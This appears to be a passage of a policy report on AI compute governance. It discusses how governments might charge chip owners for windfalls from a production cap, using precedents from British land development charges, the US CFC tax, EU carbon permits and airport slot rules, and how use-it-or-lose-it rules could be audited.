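A justified law can still distribute its burdens unfairly. A chip owner gains from the same rule that stops a newcomer from buying chips, while a software company's lucky profit has no such connection to anyone's loss. That connection is a reason for the chip owner to share the burden, but it does not show that the owner should give up the whole gain.

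### Charging for givings

The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for a taking, which means seizing property or regulating it so severely that it loses most of its value. Bell and Parchomovsky (2001), in *Givings*, argue that the government should also charge owners for a giving, which means granting them property or raising its value through regulation. The Supreme Court said in 1960 that a few people should not have to bear burdens that fairly belong to the whole public, and Bell and Parchomovsky apply the same principle to benefits. They add that a charge would give companies less reason to lobby for favours.

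They would not charge for every benefit. Their tests give different results for the two gains from a cap:

| Test | Rise in value of installed chips | Free right to buy new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Would the reverse action require compensation? | Doubtful, since courts rarely compensate owners for new competition | More likely, if the state took away a right that holders owned |
| Do a few recipients get most of the benefit? | Yes, as a few hyperscalers own most AI compute | Yes, if the law follows past holdings |
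| Did the same law also take something from the holder? | If so, reduce the charge | If so, reduce the charge |
| Could the holder refuse the benefit? | No, so charge only when the holder turns it into money | Yes, so charge when the holder accepts it |

The first row is a problem for anyone who wants to charge owners for the rise in value. Lifting a cap would reduce the value of installed chips, and under current law the state would probably owe their owners nothing. Bell and Parchomovsky are consistent because they want the law to recognise such indirect losses as well as indirect gains. A government that uses their argument to charge owners when the cap starts would have trouble explaining why it owes them nothing when the cap ends. It could avoid this problem by charging only for free rights to new chips.

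The result also depends on which rights people are assumed to start with. If people have a nearly absolute right to make and buy chips, the cap takes something from everyone, and a holder's gain makes up for little of that loss. If all property comes from the state, the state could charge for a chip's entire value. Bell and Parchomovsky start from the law as it stood just before the change, because courts do the same in takings cases. By that standard, owners had a right to use their chips but not to be protected from competition from new ones.

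### Whether holders left enough for others

John Locke thought that people could acquire unowned land by working it, as long as they wasted nothing and left "enough and as good" for everyone else. Bovens applies this to greenhouse gases. At first the atmosphere could absorb emissions harmlessly, so early factories took nothing from anyone. Once it could absorb no more, emissions had to stop growing, but the early users' claims still deserved some weight, just as a farmer's claim does after the last free land is taken.

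Chips are more like emissions than they seem. One country's emissions do not physically prevent another's. Countries compete for the right to emit only because they want to avoid harming third parties, such as the inhabitants of low-lying Tuvalu. Before the cap, a company that bought 10,000 chips usually left factories free to make 10,000 more, although this was less true in 2026, when their capacity was sold out. Developers would compete for places under a cap only because governments had decided that too much computing power was dangerous.

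This argument supports letting owners keep and use their chips more strongly than it supports letting them keep the extra rent. Bovens discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which every well in an area runs dry except one. Nozick thought the owner might be entitled to charge a monopoly price if the well survived through good management, but not if it survived by luck. A chip that gains value because the law stops factories from making more is like the well that survived by luck.

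How much latecomers lose also matters. Bovens sees little wrong with a crowded lake where only existing boat owners have licences, because newcomers can buy a licence or find another hobby. But he objects to fixing emission rights permanently at historical levels, because poor countries could not then industrialise. A well-funded start-up that cannot train a frontier model is more like the newcomer at the lake. A country whose hospitals and businesses cannot get computing power has a much stronger complaint.

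In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, Schuessler (2017) argues that Bovens's justification for grandfathering fails and offers one based on luck instead.

### The case for leaving gains and losses alone

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about what the government will do is much like any other business risk. A chip buyer takes the chance that the law will change, just as they take the chance that demand will collapse or a better chip will appear. Kaplow would normally oppose both compensating investors for losses from a new law and taking away their gains, because compensation leads them to invest too much in things that a new law is likely to restrict, and taking away gains leads them to invest too little in things that a new law will make more useful.

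Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, is more cautious. He says "excessive exuberance or carelessness" led him to overstate some earlier claims, and he offers a way to analyse each case instead of a single rule. But he still argues for considering gains and losses together, and thinks the right treatment of them would often be similar. Suppose that before any law passes, an investor sees a 10% chance of a cap, a 10% chance of a ban that makes chips worthless, and an 80% chance of neither. If the state leaves gains and losses alone, a chip is worth $23,000 on average. If the state takes the whole gain but does not compensate for the ban, the average falls to $19,350. Early investors could fairly object to that, because the chip would be worth $21,500 if no new law were possible.

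However, Kaplow's concern with incentives can also support a charge. It usually helps when investors foresee a new law and build what it will make scarce. Here, they would stockpile chips before the cap takes effect, which would work against it. A charge announced early enough would discourage this.

Holders might argue that they legitimately expected to keep whatever their chips earned. Kaplow considers such arguments circular, because laws change often and whether people can expect protection depends on whether the law normally gives it. A charge no larger than the windfall also leaves an owner with the $21,500 it could have expected without a cap. The expectation argument is much stronger against a rule that makes owners switch off their chips. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* adds that exempting existing activities can be desirable when adjusting to a new rule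 is costly. That is a reason to let old chips keep running, but not to exempt the windfall from a charge, because owners don't have to adjust anything to earn a higher rent.

A charge would be retroactive in the ordinary sense only if it applied to rent that owners collected before the law passed. A charge on later rent would still lower the return on old purchases, just as the cap raises it. Kaplow points out that almost any new rule affects the return on past investments. If an investment pays off over thirty years and a tax changes after the first, exempting that first year makes little difference.

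Ordinary profit tax already takes part of the gain. At the US federal rate of 21%, it would eventually collect about $7,700 of the $36,500, leaving the owner with about $28,800. In a similar example from Bell and Parchomovsky, new building rights add $50 million to a property's value, and a 2% property tax recovers only about $12.5 million of that in today's money. Existing taxes are therefore a good reason to reduce a charge on the gain, but not to drop it.

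The hardest objection is that the cap also stops holders from expanding. One company in an earlier example gained $3.65 billion on its installed chips but lost $4.5 billion because it could not buy 300,000 more. Bell and Parchomovsky would subtract the value of any property the same law took from the holder, but a plan to buy chips is not property, so the company could not deduct this loss under their rule. A start-up with the same plan would also lose $15,000 on each chip it could not buy, without compensation. If holders could deduct their cancelled plans, the law would compensate them for a loss that newcomers have to bear. A deposit lost on a binding order is a better reason for a deduction, as long as newcomers can also recover theirs.

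### Britain's development charge of 1947

Britain once tried to take the entire gain that a legal restriction created. Gibson (2025), in *British development taxes since 1945*, describes how the Town and Country Planning Act 1947 required permission for nearly all building. This effectively nationalised the right to develop land, and the government set up a £300 million fund to compensate owners. From July 1948, anyone who received permission had to pay the state the resulting increase in the land's value. If a field was worth £100 as farmland and £1,000 with permission to build, the farmer was supposed to sell it for £100 and the developer owed the state £900.

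The wartime government had proposed a charge of 80%. Officials raised it to 100% so that owners would gain no more from a private sale than from a forced sale to the state at the farmland price. This removed owners' reason to sell voluntarily. The threat of a forced sale was meant to replace it, but the Central Land Board, which collected the charge, had only £100,000 to buy land in its first year and made 35 compulsory purchase orders in all.

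In practice developers paid much less than the nominal rate. They negotiated with government valuers, who cut one bill from £600 to £20. The average charge in the first year was £134, when a three-bedroom house cost £1,321 to build. The government also rationed building licences, and it let developers deduct a licence's scarcity value from the charge. So a charge on the gain from one restriction could leave the gain from another untaxed. The development charge raised only £26.8 million in total.

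Gibson finds little evidence for the usual explanation of the charge's failure, which is that owners refused to sell. By November 1949 the board had assessed a charge on 44,000 developments but had received 1,100 requests to intervene because an owner would not sell. Many owners sold for more than the farmland price, and officials believed that developers were paying for the same gain twice, once to the owner and once to the state.

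A Conservative government took office in 1951. The Ministry of Housing and Local Government's *Town and Country Planning Act, 1947* (1952), a secret Cabinet memorandum, proposed a "Limited Compensation Scheme". The housing minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted to abolish the charge, but the Treasury wanted to keep it at a lower rate, perhaps 60 to 80%. Macmillan won, and the charge ended in November 1952.

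Gibson notes that the government's case for abolition contained no statistics. The government also did not argue that landowners deserved the gain, and Macmillan thought it "hardly proper" for such gains to escape tax. The episode is therefore better evidence of how hard a full charge is to collect than of whether owners owe one.

No national tax on development value replaced it until 1967, when a Labour government introduced a 40% levy that lasted three years. The Conservatives began taxing development gains again in 1973. Labour replaced their tax in 1976 with one of 80%, which the Conservatives cut to 60% and withdrew in 1985, according to the trade paper Building Design. Local authorities then relied on contributions negotiated with developers, and since 2010 authorities in England and Wales have been able to charge a levy on new floor space.

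Chip owners would find it harder than landowners to wait for a windfall charge to be repealed. A field keeps its value while its owner waits, but the owner in the worked example would lose $10,800 by leaving a chip idle for its first year. In years five to seven, however, all the profit from the chip is windfall, so a 100% charge would leave no reason to keep it running. The cap would then remove more computing power than its designers intended.

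### Four kinds of holder

The table applies the worked example's values to four holders. The start-up leases its chips for four years at the rents everyone expected before the cap.

| Holder | Gain from the cap | Does it owe anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler that rents out 100,000 of its own chips | $3.65 billion | Yes, as it collects the higher rents |
| Start-up with 1,000 leased chips | $16.3 million | Yes in principle, once it turns the gain into money |
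| University with 200 chips for its own research | $7.3 million on paper | Only if it sells the chips or rents them out |
| Company that bought 1,000 chips at $58,000 each after the cap | None | No, because the seller received the gain |

Whether a holder owes anything depends on whether it has received or saved money because of the cap, after subtracting any losses the cap caused it and anything it paid someone else for the gain. Ownership does not separate these cases, because the start-up gains without owning any chips. Innocence does not separate them either, because none of the four did anything wrong, and wealth does not, because the late buyer may be richer than the university.

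The university uses its chips for the same research as before, so a bill for $7.3 million might force it to sell them. Bell and Parchomovsky would wait to charge owners for a benefit they could not refuse until they turned it into money. Applying this rule to companies such as Google requires care, because they can turn the gain into money without selling or renting out a chip if scarcity lets them charge more for their AI services. Under the same rule, the start-up would not be charged until it sublets its chips or sells a product at a higher price because of the cap. Bell and Parchomovsky would also allow an exemption for small gains, which would cover many start-ups.

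A government should decide whether to impose a charge before the cap begins, so that the charge doesn't fall on a late buyer who paid full price. If everyone knows that a chip's next owner will owe a $36,500 charge, a buyer will pay only about $21,500 for the chip, and the original holder bears the charge through the lower price. If the government adds the charge three years later, the buyer has to pay it even though the seller received the gain. British developers who had paid landowners the full price of building land were in much the same position.

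### To whom holders might owe it

Excluded developers have a weak claim against chip owners, because it was the law that shut them out, not the owners, and many would never have bought chips anyway. Bell and Parchomovsky favour direct payment when there are few winners and losers and their gains and losses are easy to measure. They think General Motors itself should have paid the homeowners when a Michigan court let Detroit seize their homes for a GM factory in 1981. A start-up that lost a deposit because the cap cancelled its order has a comparable claim, but a company that was never founded because chips were too expensive cannot claim anything.

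The public has a broader claim, because the government creates the scarcity on the public's behalf and customers pay for it through higher prices for AI services. This claim depends on the holders' gain, so it cannot exceed that gain, and it disappears if the cap does not raise the value of chips. If a national government collected the gain and kept all of it, foreign customers would still pay higher prices and get nothing back.

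Poorer states have a different kind of claim, based on what they lose. If they have few chips when an international cap begins, the cap could keep them from catching up. Their claim is mainly against the governments that negotiate the cap, and it would stand even if a ban on use had wiped out the holders' gains. Climate policy offers a precedent. Bovens notes that in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, developed countries promised developing countries funding that would rise towards $100 billion a year by 2020.

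A government cannot promise the same money to all three groups. Those who lost deposits have the best claim to be paid first, because their losses are specific and easy to verify. The remainder could go to the public, but poor states' claims would be no smaller if a chip owner's windfall were small, so governments would have to be ready to meet those claims from other funds.

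## Choosing how to collect a payment from existing holders

Suppose a government decides to take half of the $36,500 that each installed chip gains in the worked example, or about $18,250. It could collect a one-off levy when the cap starts, a yearly charge on the extra rent, a charge when the owner sells the chip or renews a lease, or a share of the chip's computing time. Each option can raise about the same amount if rents follow the forecast, but the results differ greatly if the forecast is wrong.

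### Four ways to charge for an installed chip

With a one-off levy, each owner pays a fixed amount per chip when the cap takes effect. The government needs a register of chips and a forecast of rents for seven years, both with and without the cap. The registered owner pays, even if a tenant receives much of the gain. In the earlier example of a four-year lease, the levy would leave the owner with less than $2,000 of its gain, while the tenant would pay nothing. The law could let owners recover part of the levy from such tenants. An owner can escape the levy only by selling chips, moving them abroad or hiding them before the government counts them. But owners would owe the levy before they received most of the gain. A chip earns about $11,900 after running costs in its first year, so many owners would have to borrow or pay in instalments.

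A yearly charge takes half of the difference between a chip's actual rent and the rent it would have earned without a cap. In year three the chip earns $2.50 an hour instead of $1.41, so the owner pays about 55 cents an hour, or $3,800 for the year. The government can observe the actual rent, but it has to estimate in advance how rents would move without a cap. For chips that a company such as Google uses itself, the government would have to apply the market rent for similar chips. Two measures of the H100's hourly rent in October 2026 differ by 79 cents, and the choice between them would change a chip's yearly bill by about $2,800. Whoever collects the higher rent pays the charge, which can include a tenant who sublets. Owners could avoid the charge by calling part of the rent something else, such as by charging $1.50 an hour for the chip and $1 for compulsory technical support, or by renting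 chips cheaply to their own subsidiaries.

A charge at sale takes half of the difference between the sale price and what the chip would have been worth without a cap. After one year those values are $51,900 and $11,700, so the seller owes $20,100 and has the cash to pay it. But the charge discourages sales. If another developer could make better use of the chip and offered $60,000, the seller would keep only about $35,900 after the charge and would do better to keep the chip. The developer would have to offer more than $92,000 for the seller to gain from selling.

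Charging when leases are renewed, as well as when chips are sold, stops owners from avoiding the charge by renting chips out, but it leaves the owner's own use untaxed. That would favour companies that build AI models on their own chips over newcomers that need to buy or rent. Owners could also sell the subsidiary that holds the chips, or sign very long leases that never come up for renewal. A very low rate would do less harm. When companies transferred allowances for ozone-damaging chemicals in the early 1990s, the EPA cancelled an extra 1% of the amount transferred, so it didn't have to value the allowances.

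An owner could also pay in computing time. If it gave the government 1,500 hours a year on each chip, about a fifth of the hours that customers pay for, those hours would have a present value of $18,250 at $2.50 an hour over seven years. The government would have to check the quality of the hours as well as the number, because an owner would naturally offer its unsold hours first. In the example, each chip has 1,752 unsold hours a year, in scattered pieces that would cost the owner only 80 cents an hour to run and be of little use for training a model. The law would therefore have to require long, continuous blocks of time on interconnected chips. The owner would bear the cost unless its leases let it cut its tenants' hours.

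### If the extra rent lasts only two years

Now suppose the cap raises rent only in years two and three, perhaps because developers then learn to manage with fewer chips. The owner's total gain is $9,400 instead of $36,500. The table shows what the government collects per chip, in today's money.

| Instrument | Rent stays at $2.50 for seven years | Extra rent ends after year three |
|---|---|---|
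| One-off levy | $18,250 | $18,250 |
| Yearly charge on half the extra rent | $18,250 | $4,700 |
| Charge on half the gain, chip sold after one year | $18,250 | $4,700 if the buyer foresees the fall, $18,250 if not |
| Charge on half the gain, chip sold after three years | $13,600 | Nothing |
| 1,500 hours of computing time a year | $18,250 | $10,400 |

The levy takes nearly twice the owner's gain, leaving the owner about $8,900 worse off than if there had been no cap. Collecting computing time also takes more than the whole gain, because the owner owes the hours even when the cap adds nothing to their value. A charge at sale raises nothing if the owner collects all the extra rent before selling.

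The yearly charge takes half of the gain in both cases. It would also collect more if rents rose further than expected, which makes it the best default for chips that owners rent out. Its main weakness is that a later government could repeal it before it had raised much, since only about a tenth of the money arrives in the first two years.

### When a charge makes owners retire chips

A charge affects whether an owner keeps a chip running only if switching the chip off avoids the charge. A one-off levy is due either way, so it does not affect use. The same is true if the owner pays the levy in instalments of $3,750 a year for seven years, as long as retiring the chip does not cancel the remaining instalments.

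If retiring a chip cancels its remaining instalments, some owners will retire chips early. When the extra rent ends after year three, the chip earns only about $1,800 above its running cost in year four, so an owner facing a $3,750 instalment would scrap it a year sooner than without the charge. A yearly charge on extra rent would be zero that year, so the owner would keep the chip running. An owner who had to hand over 1,500 hours of chip time would be left with about $200, so a slightly larger fall in rent would lead the owner to shut the chip down.

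A yearly charge can also lead owners to retire chips early if the formula ignores running costs. In year six, a chip rents for $2.50 an hour under the cap and would have rented for 59 cents without it. A 90% charge on the difference is $1.72 an hour, but the owner makes only $1.70 after paying the 80 cents it costs to run the chip. The government should therefore apply the charge only to rent above the no-cap rent or the running cost, whichever is higher. A 90% charge would then leave the owner 17 cents an hour. The figures in the table assume this rule.

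Repairs need similar treatment. Suppose a chip breaks at the start of year seven and costs $8,000 to fix. Without a charge, the repair is worthwhile because the chip will earn $11,900 that year. With a 50% charge, the owner would keep only $5,950, which is less than the repair costs, so it scraps the chip. If the owner can deduct the repair before calculating the charge, it keeps $1,950, half of the remaining $3,900, and still has a reason to fix the chip.

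### The American tax on CFCs

The United States first gave away the gain from limits on ozone-damaging CFCs and then taxed it. In 1988 the EPA gave companies free allowances to make and import CFCs, in proportion to what each had made or imported in 1986. DuPont received 46% of the consumption allowances and the five American producers together received 96%, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988).

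EPA estimated that producers could make $7.2 billion in added profits as the limits pushed up prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Officials also worried that producers would delay substitutes to keep those profits. They considered charging a fee, auctioning the allowances, or requiring recycling and other controls. DuPont said it expected no windfall and that a charge would slow its work on alternatives. FTC staff rejected the general argument that producers needed the windfall to pay for research, since a company can raise money for a new product it expects to be profitable.

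The staff supported capturing the windfall but doubted that EPA could set the right fee. EPA proposed to subtract production costs from the market price, so it would have needed to know what it cost each company to make its last few units, and the companies would have had a reason to mislead it. Too high a fee would have cut production below the treaty's limit, and too low a fee would have left producers with part of the windfall. The staff preferred an auction, in which bidders reveal what the allowances are worth.

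It was unclear whether EPA had the power to do either. Richard Hembra of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, explained why in his testimony *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1989). Courts let agencies charge for specific services but were reluctant to let them levy anything like a tax, and several lower courts had limited fees to the government's own costs. If EPA switched to an auction and a court struck it down, the country might break the treaty. Hembra thought legislation was better. A chip regulator could face the same problem, so the law that creates a cap should also create any charge.

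Congress passed a tax in 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990. Pasfield and Paeffgen, in *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax* (2013), give the formula:

tax = base rate × ozone-depletion factor × pounds sold or used

The factor, which ranged from 0.1 to 10, made the most damaging chemicals the most expensive. Importers paid the same tax as domestic producers, and exporters could get it back.

On its own, this tax would have rewarded anyone who stocked up in December 1989 and sold in January at the higher price. Congress therefore added a floor stocks tax, a tax on goods that traders already hold when a rate rises. On 1 January 1990, wholesalers and other companies owed the full new rate on the CFCs they held. Every January after that, they owed the increase since the year before. A wholesaler holding a million pounds of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, owed about $1 million in January 1994, when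 the base rate rose by a dollar a pound. Producers and importers didn't owe the floor stocks tax, because they paid the ordinary tax when they sold or used their stock.

The figures for 1993 to 1995 come from Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, and the revenue for 1990 from ILSR's *CFC Phaseout*.

| Year | Base rate per pound | Total revenue | Of which floor stocks tax |
|---|---|---|---|
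| 1990 | $1.37 | $360 million | – |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757 million | $48 million |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $612 million | $53 million |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515 million | $56 million |

Revenue fell as the rate rose because the amount companies sold and used dropped from 375 million pounds in 1993 to 135 million in 1995.

Boroshok argues that the production limits would have raised prices anyway, so the tax captured money that would have gone to producers. This is right as long as the limits, and not the tax, held production down. But Hoerner credits the tax with helping to cut production well below what the treaty required, which suggests that the tax sometimes exceeded the scarcity rent and that customers paid part of it. The extra cut was good for the ozone layer, but a similar tax on new chips could leave the world with less computing power than the cap's designers intended. A levy on chips already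 made would not have this effect.

The tax also failed to keep up with scarcity because its rate rose on a fixed timetable. By the time production ended, American companies had stockpiled an estimated 90 to 150 million pounds of CFCs, which retailed at $28 to $40 a pound, though part of that price covered distribution. In January 1996 the base rate rose by 45 cents a pound.

The floor stocks tax is only a partial precedent for charging the owners of installed chips. It applied to chemicals that companies held for sale or for use in further manufacture (Tax Notes' *Sec. 52.4682-4 Floor stocks tax*), which excluded the CFCs inside a working refrigerator. A similar tax on chips would cover those in a distributor's warehouse but not those in a data centre. However, a chip's owner can rent it out at the new price, which a refrigerator's owner can't easily do with its coolant.

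Smugglers exploited both the tax and the limits. Developing countries could keep making CFCs for ten more years, so a smuggler could buy them cheaply there, evade the tax and sell at the high American price. In the mid-1990s, CFCs were second only to cocaine among goods smuggled through Miami, according to Pasfield and Paeffgen. Smugglers often labelled new chemicals as recycled, because recycled ones were exempt from the import limits.

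At first smugglers hardly needed to hide, because EPA checked the companies that had allowances but didn't know that others were importing without any. Customs officers knew who was importing but didn't know that the law restricted it. Customs became generally aware of the problem after an inspector in the Miami area had her car's air conditioning replaced and learned about the phase-out. Enforcement then improved and eventually curtailed the black market. An EPA official also told buyers to be suspicious of refrigerant that cost less than the tax on it (ACHR News' *Glancing Back CFCs Go to Washington*).

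### Whether customers would pay in the end

Owners may argue that they would pass any charge on to their customers. European power companies raised electricity prices to reflect the value of carbon permits they had received for free, which suggests that customers pay for scarcity whether or not the government charges for it. A company that used a free permit gave up the chance to sell it, so it treated the permit's price as a cost. At a permit price of €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, this added €17 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from a typical coal plant and €9.60 to one from an efficient gas plant.

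*CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimates that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed 60 to 100% of the cost of CO2 permits into wholesale electricity prices. Its estimates for 2005 were 60% for German off-peak power, 78 to 80% for Dutch power and 117% for German peak power. The last figure is probably too high because gas prices were also rising. At a permit price of €20 a tonne, the paper puts the windfall of Dutch power companies at €300 million to €600 million a year. It also cites an estimate of £800 million a year for British companies, which could have lost two thirds of their free permits and still broken even.

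In December 2008 the EU decided to end free permits for most power stations from 2013. Eight member states could still give their power stations some free permits for a transitional period (CDC Climat Research, *Auction revenues in EU ETS Phase 3*, 2013). A European Commission official told a US Senate committee that the windfall had come at the expense of public budgets (Delbeke 2009). If companies were already charging customers for the full value of their free permits, having to buy permits should not have raised electricity prices further.

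A levy on chip owners should generally not raise chip rents. When the number of chips is fixed, owners already charge as much as they can without leaving chips idle, and a levy does not make customers willing to pay more. However, a lease may require the tenant to pay any new tax, and owners who have held rents down to avoid criticism may stop doing so once they have to pay the levy. Sijm and colleagues describe German generators becoming more cautious about passing on permit costs in September 2005, during a public debate about the practice. A levy that led owners to retire chips early would also raise rents.

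Auctions took only part of the power companies' gain. In one version of Sijm and colleagues' model, which covers Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, a permit price of €20 raised yearly profits by €13.6 billion. Free permits accounted for €7.7 billion. The other €5.9 billion came from higher electricity prices, and companies would have kept it even if they had bought every permit. Nuclear plants, which needed no permits, gained the most from the higher prices. The gain from higher prices shrank to €1.7 billion when the model assumed that customers responded strongly to prices, and disappeared when it assumed that large companies were already using market power to keep prices high.

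Auctioning the right to buy new chips would also stop holders from getting that right for free, but it would not reduce their gain on chips they already had. A government that wants part of that gain needs a separate charge.

### Chips moved abroad

A national yearly charge would give owners a strong reason to move their chips abroad. In the worked example, an owner that leaves after the first year avoids charges worth $20,100 per chip. If the move takes three months, the owner loses about $3,000 per chip in profit and must also pay for transport and new data-centre space. An owner of 100,000 chips may find it hard to get enough space at once, but a smaller owner could leave quickly.

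Owners would still owe a one-off levy based on past holdings after moving their chips abroad. With a yearly charge, the government could collect the expected remaining payments when a chip leaves the country. The government should not copy the CFC tax's refund for exports. That refund made sense because the United States was taxing domestic use, but a refund on chips would pay owners to take them abroad. If an international agreement created the cap, its members could also agree on a common charge, which would leave owners fewer places to move chips to avoid it.

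### Errors in valuation

A levy of $18,250 would take only about a third of the gain if rent jumped to $3.00 under the cap and stayed there, but slightly more than the whole gain if rent fell by 10% a year.

A yearly charge can also be set at the wrong level, because it depends on an estimate of how rent would have changed without the cap. Suppose the government assumes that rent would have fallen by 25% a year, when it would have fallen by 18%. The true gain is $30,600, and a charge meant to take half of it takes about 60%. That is unfair to the owner but still leaves it better off than without a cap. At a 50% rate, the charge exceeds the whole gain only if the government's estimate of the gain is more than double the true figure.

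The government could combine the two by collecting a small levy when the cap starts and deducting it from later yearly charges. In the example, a $4,700 levy is half the owner's gain if the extra rent ends after year three. If rent stays at $2.50 for all seven years, the yearly charges would bring in another $13,550. The owner would pay half its gain in both cases, and the government would have some of the money before anyone could repeal the charge.

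## Keeping capped compute in use and open to others

An owner that has paid every charge can still keep competitors from using its chips, either by leaving some idle or by running them all on its own projects. A use-it-or-lose-it rule, which takes a scarce right away from a holder who doesn't use it, could free the idle chips. It would not help a start-up whose only possible supplier is using all its chips to train a competing model. That start-up would need mandated access, a legal duty on the owner to let others use its chips on regulated terms.

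During the 2026 shortage, idle chips were probably the smaller problem. The owner in the worked example gives up $1.70 an hour in profit for each chip it leaves switched off, and cloud providers had sold out of even their older chips. But a tight cap would make hoarding more effective, and busy airports provide evidence of how laws against hoarding work in practice.

### The 80% rule at airports

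An airport slot is permission to take off or land at a set time. Airlines hold slots in series, such as 9.15 every Monday through the summer. An airline that uses at least 80% of a series keeps it for free the next year; otherwise the whole series goes into a pool. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 95/93* (1993), which Britain kept when it left the EU, gives new entrants first claim on half of the pool unless they ask for less.

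The 20% margin lets airlines cancel flights on quiet days. Some airports think it also gives airlines little reason to use their slots more fully, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Airport slot reform* (2023), and the department has assessed a 90% requirement. But a stricter rule could lead to more pointless flights. *Competition impacts of airport slot allocation* (Kellaway, 2021) cites the CMA's 2018 advice that airlines might run flights just to keep their slots. The advice also quotes The Economist on airlines that fly smaller planes than necessary to spread their passengers over more slots.

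The pandemic made this problem much worse. Britain suspended the rule from March 2020 to October 2021, then required 50% use for one season and 70% for the next two, and returned to 80% in March 2023. The Department for Transport estimates this relief may have prevented about 300,000 near-empty flights at Heathrow over two years. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes airlines would have kept flying to save every slot, whatever the cost.

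The European Commission cut the share of airport slots that airlines had to use to 50% for the winter of 2021–22 and then proposed 64% for the summer, according to Fortune (2022). Lufthansa complained that even 50% forced it to operate 18,000 flights it did not need. The company told the German broadcaster DW that passengers could book these flights, so they were not empty "ghost flights", but that demand was weak. A regulator looking only for empty planes would therefore have missed these unneeded flights.

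The High Court judgment in *Gatwick v Secretary of State for Transport* (Johnson, 2026) describes a newer waiver. After war in the Middle East raised fuel costs, the government let airlines hand back up to 10% of their slots at an airport in each of two seasons without losing their future rights to them. By 7 July, 29 airlines had handed back 3,322 slots. Gatwick Airport argued that the ordinary rules already excused cancellations caused by a real fuel shortage, and that cancelling because fuel was expensive was a commercial decision. It lost its case, which concerned the government's powers and its four-day consultation. The government accepted that the waiver would make it harder for newcomers to build up slots. Chip owners would ask for similar relief whenever electricity prices rose, so a use rule for chips should state in advance which excuses count.

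### Prices and entry at Heathrow

Very few slots ever reach the pool. The Department for Transport's figures show how little half of it is worth to newcomers at Heathrow.

| Airport | Slots held on historic rights | Pool slots given to newcomers, summers 2016–2022 | Pool slots given to existing airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow | More than 99% | 102 | 58 |
| Gatwick | About 98% | 503 | 1,336 |

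At Gatwick, newcomers received only 27% of the pool slots, probably because they asked for fewer than half of them or could not use the times on offer.

Under the original rule, an airline generally counted as a new entrant only if it would hold no more than four slots at the airport that day, enough for two return flights. An amendment to the British rules raises the limit to six, enough for three. Either way, an airline loses its priority just as it starts to grow. The CMA thought the original rule could produce too many tiny airlines, and that helping small ones expand would do more for competition. ACI Europe, the airports' trade body, cites a 2011 study by the consultancy Steer, which found that newcomers used their slots less than other airlines did and often returned them after one or several seasons.

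Most airlines that want to enter Heathrow have to buy slots. Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one daily pair, according to Travel Weekly's *Oman Air pays record price for Heathrow slots*. Prices vary widely. Moores's *SAS Raises $75 Million From Heathrow Slot Sale* reports the same sum for two pairs. Sales are rare. International Airlines Group's *Slot Asset Values Exist Without Excess Airline Returns* (2026) counts publicly reported sales of about 27 daily pairs between 2013 and 2025, with none in six of those years.

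International Airlines Group says it knows of no material case in thirty years of an airline losing a slot under the 80% rule when it wanted to keep it. The group has a stake in the argument because it owns British Airways, which holds about half of Heathrow's slots. Its finding is still a problem for defenders of the rule, which has kept runways busy without moving many slots to new airlines. People in the industry told the Department for Transport that some airlines keep loss-making slots to hinder competitors.

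Slots alone may not be enough for a newcomer either. When British Airways' owner bought the competing airline bmi, Virgin Atlantic received some of the slots that the merger freed and started a domestic airline, Little Red, which closed within two years. Little Red flew short routes, on which margins at Heathrow are thin, so its closure is only limited evidence against such remedies.

### What would count as using a chip

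The simplest copy of the airport rule would require owners to run their chips for at least 80% of the hours in each quarter. That would be too lax for the largest owners, because Google could leave one million of its five million H100-equivalents idle, which is more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet. But the cloud company in the worked example, whose customers pay for exactly 80% of the hours, could break the rule after one slow month. An owner that offers chips at the market rent and finds no customers isn't hoarding, so the law should count hours genuinely offered at that rent as well as hours used.

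A regulator would need records to measure how much capped compute is in use or open to others. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job, including the type of chip, the hours it ran, the user and, for research, the code and data. Each company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen count three things as idle: spare chips kept ready in case others fail, downtime, and new racks that have not started work.

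In Dean and Larsen's illustration, idle compute is 7% of the total. If that is realistic, a 95% requirement would be impossible to meet and a 90% requirement would leave a margin of three percentage points. But Dean and Larsen designed the logs to verify a slowdown in AI research, and they don't think the basic method would withstand strong pressure to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, which is nearly as large as the idle share. An auditor could improve on this by comparing the logs with a register of chips and the data centre's electricity use, since a chip that draws almost no power is easy to identify.

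Measuring electricity use would not reveal fake work, because an owner could train a model it plans to delete or generate text that nobody will read. At the rent in the worked example, a company that leaves 10,000 chips idle to keep them from competitors loses $119 million a year in profit. Running junk for the same hours would add at most $56 million. A company prepared to lose $119 million might well accept a total cost of $175 million, so the rule would stop some hoarding, but the remaining hoarders would waste electricity on fake work.

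Dean and Larsen would have companies describe about 30 randomly chosen projects in each disclosure, and an auditor could sample projects the same way to look for junk computing. One useless result proves little, because most research includes failures, but hundreds of nearly identical runs whose output nobody opened would be much better evidence of junk.

The penalty cannot simply copy the airport rule, because a slot is a permission that the coordinator can give to another airline, while a government that seized chips would be taking property and would probably have to pay for it. The government could more easily bar a hoarder from buying new chips or require the hoarder to put idle hours up for sale.

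### When running more chips defeats the cap

A strict use rule applied to every company could undo part of a production cap's effect, because the cap is meant to slow AI development and idle chips don't contribute to that development. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. If the rule led it to move five of those seven idle percentage points into capability research, that research would get 8% more compute.

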